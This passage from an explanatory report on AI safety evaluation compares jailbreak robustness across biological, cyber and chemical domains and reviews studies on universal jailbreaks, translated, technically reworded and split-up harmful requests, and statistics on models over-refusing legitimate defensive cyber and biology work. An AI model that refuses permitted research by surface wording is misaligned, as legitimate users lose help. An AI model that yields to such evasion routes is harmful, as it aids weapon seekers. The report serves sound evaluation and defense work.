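Protection also varies between developers' models within the same domain. According to Davies, some of the latest models took around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals and run it without the classifiers.

Protection was uneven even within a single category of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models refused certain malicious requests but answered others of the same kind without a jailbreak. Marshall and colleagues found a similar gap in biology, where most models left the secret theme unprotected.

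These times are rough, as Davies himself says, and they depend on one team's skill and luck. The institute also doesn't name the models, and a successful attack doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. But luck is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference, especially since the institute says jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse.

Whether the level claim holds also depends on how much effort an attacker makes. Without a jailbreak, the model that took five hours to break for biology and ten minutes for other harms would presumably refuse most blunt requests in both groups. An attacker with the institute's skills and one hour to spend would probably break its protection against ordinary harms but not against biological misuse. With ten hours, the same attacker would probably break both. Failure rates in the two groups might therefore be similar for a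 careless user and for a very determined expert but very different for anyone in between, and a test at only one level of effort can easily miss this.

The institute also tested whether more capable models are harder to attack by comparing scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with success rates for attacks collected in a public competition. R² was 0.097, which means a linear relationship with capability explains only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The corresponding correlation is √0.097, or about 0.31. Under the formula used earlier for pairs of models, the more capable of two models would be the more robust about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

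The weak relationship between capability and robustness helps explain the gaps between domains. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing defenses. Developers can direct that effort at one domain and leave the others almost unchanged. If robustness came mainly from a model's general understanding, it would probably rise in every domain as models improved. However, the competition covered many kinds of malicious request, so the figure of 0.097 doesn't show how capability affects robustness in biology alone.

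### The same attacks in five domains

The institute's times are hard to compare exactly because they come from experts who adapt to each system. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on every model for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard. They counted successes separately for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber domains.

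They used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each domain. Half of the requests in each domain are technical and don't state a harmful purpose, and the other half are less technical but plainly malicious. The technical requests in each domain cover six subdomains, with six requests each. A language model drafted the technical requests, other models and the researchers checked them, and two specialists rated whether each one made scientific sense and whether it had a plausible harmless use.

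These 72 requests sample catastrophic domains much better than a general list does. The running example had only six biology requests among 300. If the 72 requests are a random sample, an observed success rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Including both technical and plainly malicious requests also makes it harder for a model to do well just by reacting to suspicious words.

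The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested them in three stages. An attack could pass in one domain and fail in another.

| Stage | Requests in each domain | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75% |

A universal jailbreak therefore had to work on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. Since 36 of those are technical and 36 plainly malicious, it had to succeed on at least half of each type. Few good attacks drop out by chance in the first stage because the bar is low. An attack that works 75% of the time has about a 3% chance of succeeding on fewer than four of the eight requests, assuming its results are independent.

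Testing found no universal jailbreaks in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 had 63 among the 1,000 random attacks and 385 among the 500 chosen by the tester, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 and 231. The estimated cost of finding one by random search was $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost above $14,000 for Claude and GPT, if such a jailbreak exists. Timm and colleagues link the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, such as the classifiers that Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

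The models that did best in one dangerous domain also did best in the others, which partly supports the ranking claim. Results within the weaker group of models are less consistent. Most of the universal jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain, though many of those chosen by the tester worked in three or more. The tester's attacks succeeded more often on average, but ranking the ten combinations of domain and weaker model by success rate gives nearly the same order for both sets of attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Some of that agreement comes from differences between the two models, but it suggests that a model's weak domains stay weak when the attacks change.

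Protection in one domain can improve without improving in the others. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology among the tester's attacks on Grok 4.3 and none among those on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as before or more. Finding one by random search in the cyber domain alone would cost about $24. The new model looks safer if judged only by the biology results, but less safe if judged by the total from the random search.

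The biological result needs some care because of the automated judge. Human reviewers checked 600 responses, mostly from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the judge missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber. It rarely made the opposite mistake, so

recorded success rate ≈ true success rate × (1 − miss rate).

If the judge missed 33% of successes for every attack, an attack that worked on all the biological requests would have a recorded success rate of 67%, too low to count as universal. In cyber, an attack with a true success rate of about 85% would qualify. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the judge recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Even so, it is probably harder for an attack to qualify in biology, so a count of zero is weaker evidence of protection there than in cyber. The fall from ten to zero is more convincing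 because the same kind of judge scored both versions.

The 75% threshold also hides some failures. An attack that worked on 53 of the 72 biological requests would not count, although it would be very useful to someone who needed only a few answers. Grok 4.5 may have had jailbreaks that fell just short of the threshold. A high threshold is still reasonable for comparing models, because it keeps a few poorly written requests from deciding the result.

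A clean result also applies only to the version tested, at the time of the test. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic made the model available again on July 1, after the problem was fixed. Timm and colleagues tested it about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreaks. Their attacks did not adapt to a model's responses, so this result doesn't show that the model would withstand a persistent expert.

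### Results from the newest models

Late 2026 testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a refusal score can depend on a classifier. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested whether versions of the model with different safeguards would help someone get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' checks.

| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Early version, biological classifiers off | 2.1% |
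| Updated version, biological classifiers off | 100% |
| Versions with full production safeguards | 100% |

OpenAI's system blocked every request to the production versions throughout the testing. Without the biological classifiers, the early version refused almost nothing, although earlier OpenAI models had refused every request under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version. In the notation above, q was about 98% and m was zero, so r was zero. Testing only the production system would have produced the same perfect score before and after the repair.

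The 2.1% figure somewhat overstates the early version's weakness, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before continuing. SecureBio points out that this kind of help could still apply to harmful sequences. The weakness also matters for the finished product, because the model's own refusals would be the main protection left if a jailbreak got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for trusted customers.

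The test also gives some reason to doubt that models share a general tendency to refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was at least as good as its predecessor on SecureBio's virology questions, but it initially refused far less on this task. Its developer presumably did not intend to remove those refusals. A change in training can evidently weaken protection against one danger without anyone noticing, and a general list of harmful requests probably would not include enough expert biology to reveal it.

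Chemical and biological results for the same model seem to be closer together. In Gray Swan's jailbreak tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had a break rate per attempt of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released the same day, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

All three models were weaker on biology than on chemistry, and Astra's biological rate was about twice its chemical rate. The chemical rate would have been a reasonable rough estimate of the biological rate, wrong by a factor of about two at most, whereas attack time differed thirtyfold between biology and other harms. The level claim probably works best for these two domains because they require similar knowledge and developers often protect them with the same safeguards. Chemical results may not predict cyber results as well.

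OpenAI's system cards, which accompany its new models, cover general and catastrophic harms separately, as Anthropic's do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers everyday harmful requests and general jailbreak tests in early chapters, and assesses catastrophic capabilities much later under "Preparedness", the company's name for its work on severe risks. The card for the newer GPT-6.2 models, reviewed part by part in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has separate headings for biological and cyber threats.

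### Two errors from one score

A general score can overstate a model's robustness in one domain and understate it in another. Suppose a benchmark tests a model on 300 requests under a known jailbreak, and the model has a strong classifier for biology but nothing comparable for cyber. The numbers below are invented.

| Domain | Requests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 30 | 1% |
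| Cyber | 30 | 40% |
| Other harms | 240 | 15% |
| Whole benchmark | 300 | 16.1% |

The overall failure rate of 16.1% is the average weighted by the number of requests, (30 × 1% + 30 × 40% + 240 × 15%) ÷ 300. It is about 16 times the actual rate in biology, where the classifier works, and less than half the actual rate in cyber, where there is no classifier.

Changes in the overall rate over time are just as easy to misread. If the developer added a cyber classifier that cut the cyber rate from 40% to 2%, the overall rate would fall from 16.1% to 12.3%. This would look like a general improvement, although the model would handle 270 of the 300 requests as before. If the developer instead cut the biological rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the overall rate would fall by only 0.09 percentage points.

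Scores also depend on which safeguards are running during the test. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include safety classifiers, but runs open-weight models without them. Leaving them out is a sensible way to imitate a motivated attacker, who would not add a filter to a downloaded model. But the score could greatly understate protection when a company runs an open model behind its own filters. A score can also overstate protection if a company tests a closed model with every safeguard on and then gives some customers access with fewer.

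Overstating protection is usually more dangerous than understating it. A general score that makes a well-guarded biology system look weak may lead a buyer to choose a different product or a developer to do unnecessary work. But if the score makes a poorly guarded cyber system look strong, people may not look for the problem until an attacker finds it. Publishing a rate for each domain would prevent many of these errors, if each domain had enough requests to make its rate meaningful.

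### Whether weakness carries over

Timm and colleagues argue that weak safeguards in one domain suggest weak safeguards in others, even if strong safeguards don't carry over. Developers have put the most effort into preventing misuse for biological weapons and offensive cyber, so a model whose safeguards fail there is likely to fail in less protected domains too. If this is right, a tester could examine those two domains and learn something about many others.

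Good evidence supports part of the argument. The model that Davies described took much longer to jailbreak on biological misuse than on other harms, which is the order the argument assumes. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain, including terrorism and chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. The level claim is close to true for a model like this, because it has almost no protection in any domain.

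Grok 4.5 is a harder case because it was weak in cyber, supposedly one of the two best-protected domains, but had no universal jailbreaks in biology. Cyber may be among the best-protected domains across the industry but not at a particular company. The argument therefore works only if one knows where the developer has focused its effort, and outsiders often don't know this.

Some untested harms may be easier to protect against than cyber misuse. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without hurting ordinary users. Sexual material involving children has almost no legitimate uses, so a developer can block it strictly, whereas cybersecurity defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. A model could therefore be weak on cyber misuse and very strong on child safety. Weak cyber safeguards are stronger evidence of weak safeguards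 against fraud or harassment, where developers have less reason to build expensive protections.

Timm and colleagues say that a model that is weak in biology is likely to be weak elsewhere. If this were true of every such model, any model that was strong elsewhere would have to be strong in biology, which is close to what people infer from a general refusal score. But because the connection is only likely, strength elsewhere doesn't by itself show that a model is strong in biology.

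In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 50 are weak in biology and 50 are strong. Of the weak ones, 45 are also weak on other harms, so the argument that weakness in biology predicts weakness on other harms is right 90% of the time. Of the strong ones, another 45 are weak on other harms because their developers protected only biology. That leaves ten models that are strong on other harms, and only five of them are strong in biology. The argument could therefore be quite reliable for models that are weak in biology, but give a buyer almost no help in judging whether a model that is strong on other harms is also strong in biology.

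Strong protection also has to include resistance to jailbreaks, which a high refusal score on plain requests doesn't show. When Timm and colleagues tried their chemical and explosives requests without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all of them, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

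## Whether refusals hold for expert, disguised and translated requests

A model can refuse nearly every blunt request in a dangerous domain and still answer someone who asks for the same information in technical language. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) sent OpenAI's o3 two questions that asked for the same figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the question that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that opened by asking how to light the material at a distance.

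This is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the requests that developers used to train or test a model and those it later receives, here within one domain. The requests on AdvBench and HarmBench often state their harmful purpose openly, but a specialist's dangerous request may read like ordinary research or security work. The level claim can therefore fail even when the listed and unlisted requests are both about biology and nobody uses a jailbreak.

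### Why refusals depend on wording

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. The second, mismatched generalization, is more important here. A model's general abilities extend to many kinds of request that its safety training doesn't reach. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this to general abilities coming from a vast amount of text, while safety training uses relatively little and tends to overfit to the patterns in its examples. A model may understand a question in specialist jargon or a rare language well enough to answer it, but never have seen an example of refusing one like it.

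In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which patterns a model learns from refusal training. Suppose a training set pairs a refusal with a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The harm lies in the deception, but the request also contains harmless phrases such as "create a video" and "can you help me". Training links the whole request to the refusal, so these phrases can become cues for refusing too. The team calls such cues refusal triggers.

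To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests so that the harm disappeared and the rest stayed. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a cabinet legally. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. The team trained an "uncensored" Llama 3 model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, minimizing

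total loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers),

where a larger α puts more weight on refusing. The table shows how often the model refused the rewritten requests, all of them harmless, when α was 0.2.

| Harmless request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, other wording kept | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Reworded with the same content | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
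| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

In Xue and colleagues' tests, the model refused less often as the wording of requests moved away from its training examples, but it still refused nearly half of the most distant ones. If refusals of dangerous requests follow the same pattern, a model would be less likely to refuse an expert whose wording is far from anything in the training set. The researchers didn't test that directly, and they used small open models with much cruder safety training than a commercial system gets.

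Better examples did help. When the harmless half of the training data was a generic set of about 22,000 examples, the model refused 95.8% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 248 harmless examples built from the triggers themselves, it refused 1.0%. The model also became somewhat easier to misuse, with compliance on SORRY-Bench rising from 1.4% to 8.0%. These figures are approximate because they come from searching for refusal phrases, but the drop from 96% to 1% is too large for misclassified responses to explain.

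### Defenders who sound like attackers

The same problem occurs in real cybersecurity use, because defenders and attackers talk about the same things. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them. Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

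Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Keywords can't explain most of the refusals, though, because the percentages imply that only about 5% of the requests contained such words, and roughly 250 of the 291 refusals involved none of them. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. A classifier given only whether a request contained the keywords or a claim of authorization ranked a random refused request above a random answered one 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, did so 83% of the time. The models seem to have learned to refuse a broad range of requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones, including much defensive work.

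Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students indicated they had permission, by mentioning the competition or their defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Some of this gap could come from differences between the tasks, but removing the statements from the same requests also lowered refusals, from 21.8% to 13.7%. A model has good reason to ignore a claim it can't check, but these claims made refusal more likely. This may be because attackers often claim to be security researchers.

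Models most often refused the tasks that most resemble attacking. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against intruders and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none about reading logs. These rates are probably a little high because they include evasive, generic answers.

All of these errors are false alarms, so the study doesn't show how often the same models would help a real attacker. It does show that their refusals depended much more on what a request resembled than on what the user was doing. An attacker whose request resembles routine administration would benefit from the same weakness.

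### Hazards hidden in ordinary-looking tasks

*BioSecBench-Refusal* measures how often agents that can open files and run analyses help with hazardous biology tasks or refuse legitimate ones. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, each adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that look like normal research but conceal a hazard. In one hazardous task, the user asks for help producing a protein but gives only its sequence, which the agent must analyze to discover that the protein is a toxin. In one routine task, the user names a snake toxin and asks for molecules that bind to it, as antivenom researchers do.

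The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on legitimate, routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks that concealed a hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Even the combination that refused the most hazardous tasks failed to refuse 38% of them.

Most refusals came from filters that the model's provider applies before the model starts reasoning. For GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. A filter that checks only the text of a request can't detect a hazard in an attached file. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. The gain is modest, and it comes from a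 small number of runs because the filters still blocked many tasks before the agents could judge them.

Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates on routine tasks and concealed ones had a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary from one of the organizations behind the benchmark, takes this as a sign that surface text triggers the refusals in both sets. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because the combinations come from only four providers and several share a model. A few providers that are strict about all biology would produce the same pattern. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, since those tasks are full of words like "pathogen" that the concealed ones avoid.

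Models refuse some disguised requests. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks, includes one about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The prompt hides that purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. The two Claude models also refused more than half of the samples of a task on designing DNA fragments. Only GPT-5.4 refused any samples of a task on programming a laboratory robot.

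The perfect result on DNA checks is encouraging, though developers may have trained for that danger specifically. The result also didn't always carry over to later models. Without its biological classifiers, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost nothing in SecureBio's similar test.

### Refusing often and refusing the right requests

Because of these two kinds of error, a model with a high refusal rate can still be poor at distinguishing dangerous requests from legitimate ones. In a hypothetical example, two models receive the same 200 biology requests, half of them dangerous and half legitimate. Within each half, 50 requests use alarming language and 50 use neutral technical language. Model P's refusals depend mostly on the language, and model Q's depend mostly on the substance.

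| Requests (50 of each) | Refused by P | Refused by Q |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alarming language | 50 | 50 |
| Dangerous, neutral language | 5 | 40 |
| Legitimate, alarming language | 45 | 8 |
| Legitimate, neutral language | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Both models refuse 50% of all requests, and both would score 100% on a benchmark of bluntly worded dangerous requests. But P answers 45 of the 50 dangerous requests that are worded neutrally, while Q answers 10. P also refuses far more legitimate researchers.

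A simple way to separate the two models is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = (share of dangerous requests refused) − (share of legitimate requests refused).

For P, J is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. For Q, it is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. A model that refused everything or answered everything would score zero.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) applied this measure to 19 models. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set request the same kind of protein-design work, each on a different target: an ordinary human protein (the benign tier), a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism (dual-use). Because the task stays the same, differences in refusal within a set should mostly reflect the target. Every model received each prompt five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1%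 for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

The team also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests with no legitimate purpose, which any careful model should refuse. The last column of the table shows the results for these requests.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Plainly harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
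| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.064 | 89.3% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but it treated human proteins and toxins almost identically. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often overall and had the best J. A rising refusal rate can also be misleading about safety. The overall rate rose from 75.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.9% for Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt. Of the 23 prompts that only Opus 4.7 mostly refused, 21 were about ordinary human proteins.

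The plainly harmful requests stand in for a conventional benchmark, so the last column allows a rough test of the level claim within biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the plainly harmful requests but only 17% of the dual-use ones. Nemotron's refusal rate fell from 89% to 7%. GPT-5.4 Mini refused more of the dual-use requests than the plainly harmful ones, so models don't consistently refuse plainly harmful requests most. Gemini and Grok are almost the same in the last column but behave very differently on the harder prompts.

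A large caveat applies to both that comparison and J here, because refusing a dual-use prompt isn't clearly correct. The sample prompt that Weidener and colleagues publish asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. Such a protein might well be useful as an antidote, so a model that understood the request could reasonably help. A high J on this benchmark therefore shows that a model responds to how tightly authorities control the target, which is a rough proxy for danger. The invented example assumed correct labels, and assigning those is the hard part in real biology.

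The rates also exclude partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hedged or incomplete help on 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and eight other models did so on at least 10% of them while refusing fewer than half. Whether that is good or bad depends on what the answers left out.

### Professional disguises in several domains

People can disguise a request with more than neutral words. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced testers at the company Scale AI wrote prompts that use various tactics to get help with terrorism, organized crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. These prompts are jailbreaks in the sense used here, so they are a harder test than plain requests. The full set has 1,010 prompts, of which 500 are public.

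Each prompt comes with a harmless request on the same topic and a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response names specific materials for an explosive. Three language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. A model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, so vague responses score lower than detailed ones. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests that the model declines.

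Among 26 models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, but also the highest over-refusal score, 21.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly the reverse, with a risk score of 66.3 and an over-refusal score of 1.4. These two models could differ only in how readily they refuse. OpenAI's o1 is more encouraging because its risk score of 21.7 came with an over-refusal score of only 5.2. It must have been distinguishing harmful from harmless requests more accurately than a model that just refuses more.

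Knight and colleagues give risk scores by domain for five open-weight models.

| Model | Political violence and terrorism | Crime and fraud | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 |

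No model's scores differ by more than five points across the three domains, and the models rank in nearly the same order in each. This is some of the best evidence for both the ranking claim and the level claim. A buyer could have predicted these models' weapons scores quite accurately knowing only how they handled crime and fraud.

The result probably depends on two features of the test. First, anyone can run these models without domain-specific classifiers, so there was less to make one domain much safer than another. Second, the same testers wrote the prompts in every domain and kept working until they got past some model's safeguards, which would tend to make the domains similarly difficult. Under those conditions, a model's general resistance to clever framing may matter more than its knowledge of any one subject.

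Despite the close averages, most of the 26 models found biological prompts especially hard to handle safely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's risk score on them was 70.2. However, the public set has only 30 biological prompts. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the testers were experts in attacking models rather than in biology or chemistry. The team also left out offensive cyber because it is hard to separate from legitimate security work. *FORTRESS* is therefore good evidence about skilled disguise but much weaker evidence about requests that only a specialist would think to make.

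### Translated requests

Translating a request completely changes its wording but hardly changes its meaning, so it is useful for testing whether a model refuses because of what a request means. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) produced versions of HarmBench's 200 short, direct requests in 60 languages. A language model replaced the harmful terms in each request with labeled blanks, translated the rest, and filled in the blanks in the new language. Filling the same blanks with innocent terms produced matching harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates without a jailbreak, with the translated figures averaged across languages.

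| Model | Original English | Translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo and GPT-OSS both look perfect at refusing harmful requests in English. When the requests are translated, Olmo gives harmful answers to about one in seven. GPT-OSS still refuses almost all of them, but it also refuses nearly a third of the harmless requests. Llama has the worst English score of the five models but does better than Olmo in translation, so an English-only benchmark would wrongly rank Olmo above Llama for most of the world's languages.

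Llama's lower rate after translation may not be due to language alone, because the new versions also contain different details and some paraphrases, which may make a request easier or harder to refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues made a further set that refers to local groups, institutions and events. With the wording otherwise fixed, requests with local details got harmful answers about as often as those with generic details, but the two versions had fewer than half of their successful requests in common. Testing only one version of each request therefore misses many of a model's failures, even when the average rate is right.

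Refusal training can carry over to languages it didn't include, much as it partly carries over to other kinds of harm. The team gave Olmo 3 7B two further stages of safety training on multilingual examples, and its rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench versions fell from 21.5% to 2.9%. In their experiments, safety improved nearly as much in languages left out of the training as in those included. The model also refused 19.8% of requests labelled harmless, up from 2.7%. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of the extra refusals may have been justified.

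Qwen3.5 kept both error rates low on this test, so a model can be safe in many languages without refusing everything. But the test uses HarmBench requests, most of which state their purpose plainly in every language. The low rates don't cover a dangerous technical question in a rare language, which would combine a change in the type of request with a change in language.

### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

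Some misuse involves no harmful request. Brown and colleagues point to a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but did not ask it how to build a bomb. Each answer might be harmless by itself, and a refusal benchmark that scores one request at a time cannot measure their combined effect.

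Uplift, the attacker's success rate with the strong model minus that of a weak, unguarded one, is a better measure for such cases. Brown and colleagues set three conditions that the tasks have to meet for the result to mean anything:

- The weak model can't do them, since otherwise the strong model adds nothing.
- The strong model refuses them when someone asks directly, since otherwise there is no safeguard to test.
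- A strong model without safeguards can do them, since otherwise a failed attack might only show that the task was too hard.

Few existing tests meet all three conditions. General lists of harmful requests usually fail the first, and tests of dangerous knowledge often fail the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading dataset on dangerous knowledge. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and ended up with 50 in biology that met all the conditions.

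On those 50 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. Attackers who split a question into several harmless-looking requests got the right answer about half the time. Suppose the weak model scores 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options. Direct requests then give an uplift of about −24 points, so an attacker would do better to guess. Splitting the question gives an uplift of roughly 25 points, which a test using only direct requests would miss.

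With 50 questions, these rates could easily be off by more than ten points. The team also treated an answer as correct when several strong models agreed on it, and choosing the right option is far from producing a weapon. These limitations still don't easily explain the gap between 1% and 50%. A model can evidently refuse dangerous questions without withholding the knowledge needed to answer them.

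Better refusal training can't fully protect against a harmful request split into harmless parts, because a model that refused every such part would be useless for ordinary science. Brown and colleagues suggest monitoring a user's requests together over time, and their early results are promising. This works only if the developer can link the requests to one person.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

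OpenAI's reply to disguised requests is to pay less attention to what the user seems to want and more to what the answer contains. Yuan and colleagues call this safe-completion training, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5. During training, one grader rates how safe a response is, s, and another rates how helpful it is, h, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

reward = h × s.

A detailed but dangerous answer gets a reward of zero, because its safety score, s, is zero. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it might score 1 × 0.2. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous specifics might score 1 × 0.6. The model so trained learns to help as far as it safely can, whether or not the request sounds suspicious. When given the engineering-style question that o3 answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested that the user consult safety standards and a licensed professional.

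Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe responses was nine percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and ten points higher on malicious ones, and its responses were also more helpful. Because the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, the team also trained a pair of models that differed only in the type of safety training. In this pair, safe-completion training still improved safety on dual-use prompts, but safety on malicious prompts stayed about the same.

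In the matched pair, safe-completion training made responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale, but no safer. GPT-5 Thinking was considerably safer than o3 on the same prompts, so much of that improvement may have come from other differences between the two models. Graders considered 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

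Most of these results come from OpenAI's own policies and graders. In a separate check, outside reviewers who hadn't seen the policies rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. That supports the direction of the finding, though ordinary reviewers may not recognize dangerous virology details.

Judging the answer should help when a request is worded neutrally, since a dangerous answer is dangerous however the question was phrased. It should help less when a user collects many answers that are harmless on their own, because each can earn a full safety score.

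Refusal rates can be hard to interpret because a model can give a safe, general answer without refusing. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would count that answer as a successful attack. Rubrics like those in *FORTRESS* avoid this mistake by checking for specific dangerous content, but an expert has to write one for every request.

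## What a finite list can say about rare failures

Suppose a model refuses every request on a list and the judge makes no mistakes. The observed attack success rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher because the list is only a sample. The size of that difference matters for harms where one success could kill many people.

### A list with no failures

Let p be the chance that the model answers a harmful request drawn at random from the same source as the list. If the requests are independent, the chance that it refuses all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make a perfect score only 5% likely:

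(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n for lists of more than about 30 requests.

If a model refused all 398 requests in the HELM version of HarmBench, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of answering similar requests would be 1 − 0.05^(1/398), or about 0.75%. For the 56 chemical and biological requests alone, the limit would be about 5.2%, so a model could refuse all of them and still answer one in 20 similar requests.

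Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would get a perfect score by luck.

| True failure rate | 250 requests | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests |
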